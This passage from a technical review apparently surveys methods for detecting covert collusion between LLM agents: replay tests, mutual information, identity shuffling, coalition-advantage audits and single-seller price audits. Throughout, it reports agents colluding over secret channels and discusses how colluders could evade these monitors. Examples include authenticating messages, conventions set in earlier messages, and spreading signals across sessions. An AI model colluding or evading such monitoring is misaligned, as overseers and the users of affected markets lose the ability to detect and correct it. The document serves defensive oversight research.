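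The test also misses collusion that needs no messages. Two sellers with a joint reward can both keep their prices high because doing so increases that reward, and the gap in those markets was close to zero. A gap could also appear between honest agents that have worked together long enough to develop a shorthand. The measure detects a private convention but not its purpose, which someone still has to investigate.

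The usefulness of a same-model outsider also depends on where the code is stored. In the experiment, the operator could have read the code in the partner's logged prompt. If the agents learn a code in training, an outsider with the same weights has learned it too, and the gap shrinks. A same-model outsider is therefore most useful when the code is outside the weights but hard to find by reading, for instance when a convention has developed in private notes that are too long or cryptic for anyone to notice it.

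Colluders might also prepare for the test. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that once agents can authenticate their messages, an overseer can no longer probe them by posing as a collaborator. Denamganaï accepts that authentication would also defeat the replay. That may be too pessimistic for simple forms of authentication. A partner that ignores a reworded message because it fails an authenticity check has still changed its behaviour, which is what the test measures. A partner that behaved innocently in every replay would evade the test, but its replies to the unchanged message would then no longer match the log. A convention set up in earlier messages is a more basic problem, because the test rewords only the latest message.

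### When the listener's model changes

This test uses a listener as its reference instead of a collection of innocent texts. If an operator moves all its agents to a new model, the partner and the outsider change together, and the operator measures the chance variation in their replies again. The speaker's model matters even less, because the replay never runs it. So the test should still work after many changes of source that would break a text classifier.

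That is an inference, since Denamganaï tested only one model. The closest test to a change of source was a rerun in which the outsider came from a different hosting company and also knew the partner's previous price. The gap with the code was 0.59, compared with 0.62 in the original run, and the gap without it was −0.01, compared with −0.03.

The mismatch returns when the operator can't use a copy of the partner's model as the outsider, either because the code may be in the weights or because the partner's owner won't share the model. Denamganaï proposes an outsider from another provider but hasn't tested one. That outsider may be more or less sensitive to phrasing than the partner. If rewording a message shifts an honest partner's actions by 0.25 and the outsider's by 0.05, the gap is 0.20 even though there is no code. If the outsider's shift is instead 0.25, a code that raises the partner's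 from 0.05 to 0.30 leaves a gap of only 0.05.

An operator could correct for this by measuring the usual gap between the two models on messages from speakers that share no code with the partner. But the test would then need honest examples from each new pair of models, much as other detectors need covers from each new source.

One of the study's controls could also help detect a change in the listener model. When the unchanged prompt was replayed, the most common reply matched the logged action in 84% of turns in the earlier markets and 92% in the later ones. A fall in this figure might indicate that a provider had replaced the model without announcing it. The check would be weak, though, because there are only four possible actions (lower, hold, raise or withdraw) and two different models could often choose the same one. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the operator can no longer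 replay the old logs faithfully.

### Patterns across many agents

Other tests ignore what any one message does and look for statistical links between agents. Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, found that the mutual information between players' actions gives a good indication of collusion. For two agents with actions $a$ and $b$,

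$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The mutual information between two agents' actions is zero when knowing one agent's action doesn't help an observer predict the other's. If two sellers each lower their prices half the time and make the same choice in 80% of rounds, the mutual information is 0.28 bits per round.

Honest agents' actions can also be linked, because the agents react to the same events, and how strongly depends on their model. Suppose demand falls in half of the rounds. Sellers on an old model lower their prices in 70% of those rounds and in 30% of the others, without communicating. The mutual information between two sellers' decisions is 0.02 bits. Sellers on a new model follow demand more closely, lowering prices in 90% of the rounds when demand falls and in 10% of the others. Their mutual information is 0.32 bits, more than for the colluders above.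 An operator who kept the old threshold would flag these honest sellers.

Calculating the mutual information separately for rounds with falling demand and for the rest brings both honest figures back to zero. This works only for shared influences that the auditor knows about. Agents built on the same model may share others, such as a tendency to interpret news the same way, so I expect false alarms to rise when a market moves from a mixture of models to a single one.

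Identity shuffling tests whether it matters which agent did what. The auditor takes a statistic, such as how often supplier 3 wins a contract just after supplier 1, and recalculates it many times with the suppliers' names shuffled. If the real count is 14 and the shuffled counts average 8 with a standard deviation of 2, the real count is three standard deviations above average. The comparison assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, but a supplier that switches to a better model may win more often than its rivals and stand out without any covert messaging. Shuffling names only among agents on the same model would avoid this, but it is impossible if every supplier uses a different one. Small groups also limit the test. Three suppliers can be relabelled in only six ways, so if each relabelling applies to a whole run, the false-alarm rate can't be set below one in six.

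*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, an August 2026 proposal by Mohamed Chahine Ghanem, combines both tests with three other kinds of evidence: unusual word frequencies, the timing of messages, and patterns in tool calls. A classifier merges them into one score, and honest control runs set the threshold. Ghanem labels every number in the results tables as an illustrative placeholder, so the paper provides no evidence of how well the design performs. The planned experiments include populations that mix several models, which would be a useful test of mismatch. Timing looks especially fragile, since faster processors would shorten the intervals between messages even if the agents stayed the same.

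An earlier paper, *Audit the Whisper* (Tailor, 2025), also works from traces. Mohsin and Rahman say it combines text-based tests over repeated runs of a fixed group. Ghanem reports that it relies on mutual information, that the agents in its experiments had no tools, and that colluders could vary their code only within one family.

### Auditing what agents gave up

A test can also ignore messages and ask who gained. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, set agents cooperative tasks, such as scheduling meetings or sharing out software work, in which an auditor can calculate the reward for any combination of choices. They measure each agent's "regret", but in a different sense from a detector's regret on a new source. Here it means forgone reward, the amount by which agent $i$ could have improved its own reward $r_i$ by choosing differently while everyone else's choices $x_{-i}$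 stayed the same:

$$\delta_i=\max_{x'_i} r_i(x'_i,x_{-i})-r_i(x_i,x_{-i})$$

The *coalition advantage* is the average reward forgone by the other agents minus the average forgone by the suspected colluders. If two suspects gave up 1 and 3 points and the other two agents gave up 5 and 7, the advantage is $6-2=4$.

In the control runs, all agents talked on one public channel. Nakamura and colleagues then gave two agents a secret channel and either kept their ordinary prompts or told them to maximise their combined reward. They tried this with 19 models and had another model, GPT-5.4, score the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

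| Change from the control runs | Ordinary prompts | Told to maximise joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Message score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues call the behaviour with ordinary prompts "unprompted collusion" and conclude that most models show a tendency towards it. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, which is weak support for that conclusion. If the secret channel made no difference and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 would rise about a third of the time. A secret channel also lets two agents exchange more information, which could help them even if they aren't colluding, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this effect from that of secrecy. Giving the pair an equally large channel that everyone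 can read would be a better control.

The experiments show why it helps to check agents' actions as well as their messages. Message scores and coalition advantage were weakly correlated (−0.24 and −0.14), and some agents planned in writing to collude but then made ordinary choices. In a simulated hospital, some coalitions tried to benefit themselves without harming the overall result. Those that included the agent in charge of shared resources mostly succeeded, and overall performance stayed about the same as without collusion, so an operator who tracked only overall performance would have missed them.

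Most of the teams used the same model for every agent, so poor decisions would tend to affect both sides of the subtraction. In a mixed team, two honest agents on a stronger model might forgo less reward than the rest and appear to have an advantage. This is an inference, but it would be easy to test. The measure also requires the auditor to know which agents to suspect. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and checking each pair at a 1% false-alarm rate could produce a false alarm in up to 28% of honest runs.

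For pricing, an audit may need only one seller's records. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, ask whether the seller could have earned more by consistently replacing some of its prices with others. If $\pi_t$ gives the probabilities of its prices $p$ in round $t$, and $u_t(p)$ is its profit at price $p$, the measure is

$$R=\max_{\sigma}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_t}\big[u_t(\sigma(p))-u_t(p)\big]$$

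where $\sigma$ is any rule that maps each price to a replacement. A competitive seller should leave little profit on the table, while a colluding one passes up chances to undercut its rivals. This could catch some of the collusion through shared incentives that a replay misses. The audit in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) required the seller to give every possible price some chance of appearing. The newer version drops that requirement by assuming the worst about prices the seller never posts.

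The auditor must know roughly what the seller's costs are. Suppose a seller charges 10 and sells to 40% of customers, when a price of 8 would have sold to 60%. If its true cost is 2, it earns 3.2 per customer approached but could have earned 3.6, which looks suspicious. But if the auditor considers a cost of 6 plausible, charging 10 earns 1.6 and charging 8 earns only 1.2, so the higher price looks reasonable. Hartline and colleagues found that sellers can pass the audit this way, and they warn that the audit needs a large amount of data.

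The audit doesn't compare a seller with an earlier model, so replacing the model doesn't make the reference out of date. But a seller that prices badly also fails the audit. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good pricing algorithms are readily available. It is harder to accept for a general-purpose language model, which might miss out on profit through poor arithmetic.

### What the honest runs must contain

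| Test | What it needs from honest runs |
|---|---|
| Replay with a copy of the partner | Nothing to calculate the gap, but honest markets to set a threshold for an alarm |
| Replay with a different model as outsider | The usual gap between the two models |
| Mutual information | The usual link between agents facing the same events |
| Identity shuffling | Evidence that the agents being shuffled are interchangeable |
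| Timing and tool calls | Typical intervals and call sequences on the current software |
| Coalition advantage | The same tasks and models without a secret channel |
| Single-seller price audit | None, but it needs price probabilities and a plausible range of costs |

Tests with a conformal threshold need a whole run for each honest example, so a false-alarm limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 honest runs. A new model may require a new set of runs.

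The honest runs also need to include more than ordinary agents. Mohsin and Rahman trained a simple classifier on message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size. Its AUROC was 0.88 for separating colluders from ordinary agents, but only 0.54 for separating them from agents that had received the same instructions and refused them. A trace test calibrated only on ordinary agents could therefore, like the probes, mostly detect extra instructions. Honest runs should include agents that coordinate openly or privately for legitimate reasons.

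Tests that wait for the outcome can also make a detector look better than it is. In the same committees, a rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.99, but it could not be used before the vote. Its score was that high because the test counted collusion only when it had succeeded, and 588 of the 1,000 attempts failed. On code review, where honest reviewers also sometimes approve flawed changes, the rule's AUROC was still 0.98, but it caught only 15% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate.

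### Agents from several organisations

Ghanem's main example is a procurement platform on which competing firms' agents submit bids. The platform can record only the agents' outward behaviour, and may miss messages sent elsewhere. Ghanem adapts the earlier limit on recall, based on total variation distance, to this partial view. If the whole trace has a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ (in natural logarithms) between innocent and colluding behaviour, and the platform observes a fraction $\rho$ of the colluders' messages, then

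$$\text{recall}\le \text{false-alarm rate}+\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon/2}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.02$ and a 1% false-alarm rate, recall can't exceed 11% with the full trace or 6% with a quarter of it. This assumes that each message adds separate evidence. If colluders repeat themselves, missing some messages reduces the monitor's recall less.

A firm on such a platform still has its own agent's logs and can replay them, so it could test whether the agent reacts to the exact wording of outside messages. The test wouldn't need the sender's model, and its reference wouldn't change if the sender switched models. Nobody has reported trying this across organisations. The test would also reveal collusion only to the firm whose agent took part, and that firm may profit from the collusion.

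Colluders can also spread a message over many sessions so that no single session looks unusual. Ghanem suggests joining an agent's sessions under a stable identifier before testing them. How well this works is unknown. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions among 116 papers published up to April 2026. If an agent's owner replaces its model between sessions but keeps the identifier, the joined record would mix behavior from two source models.
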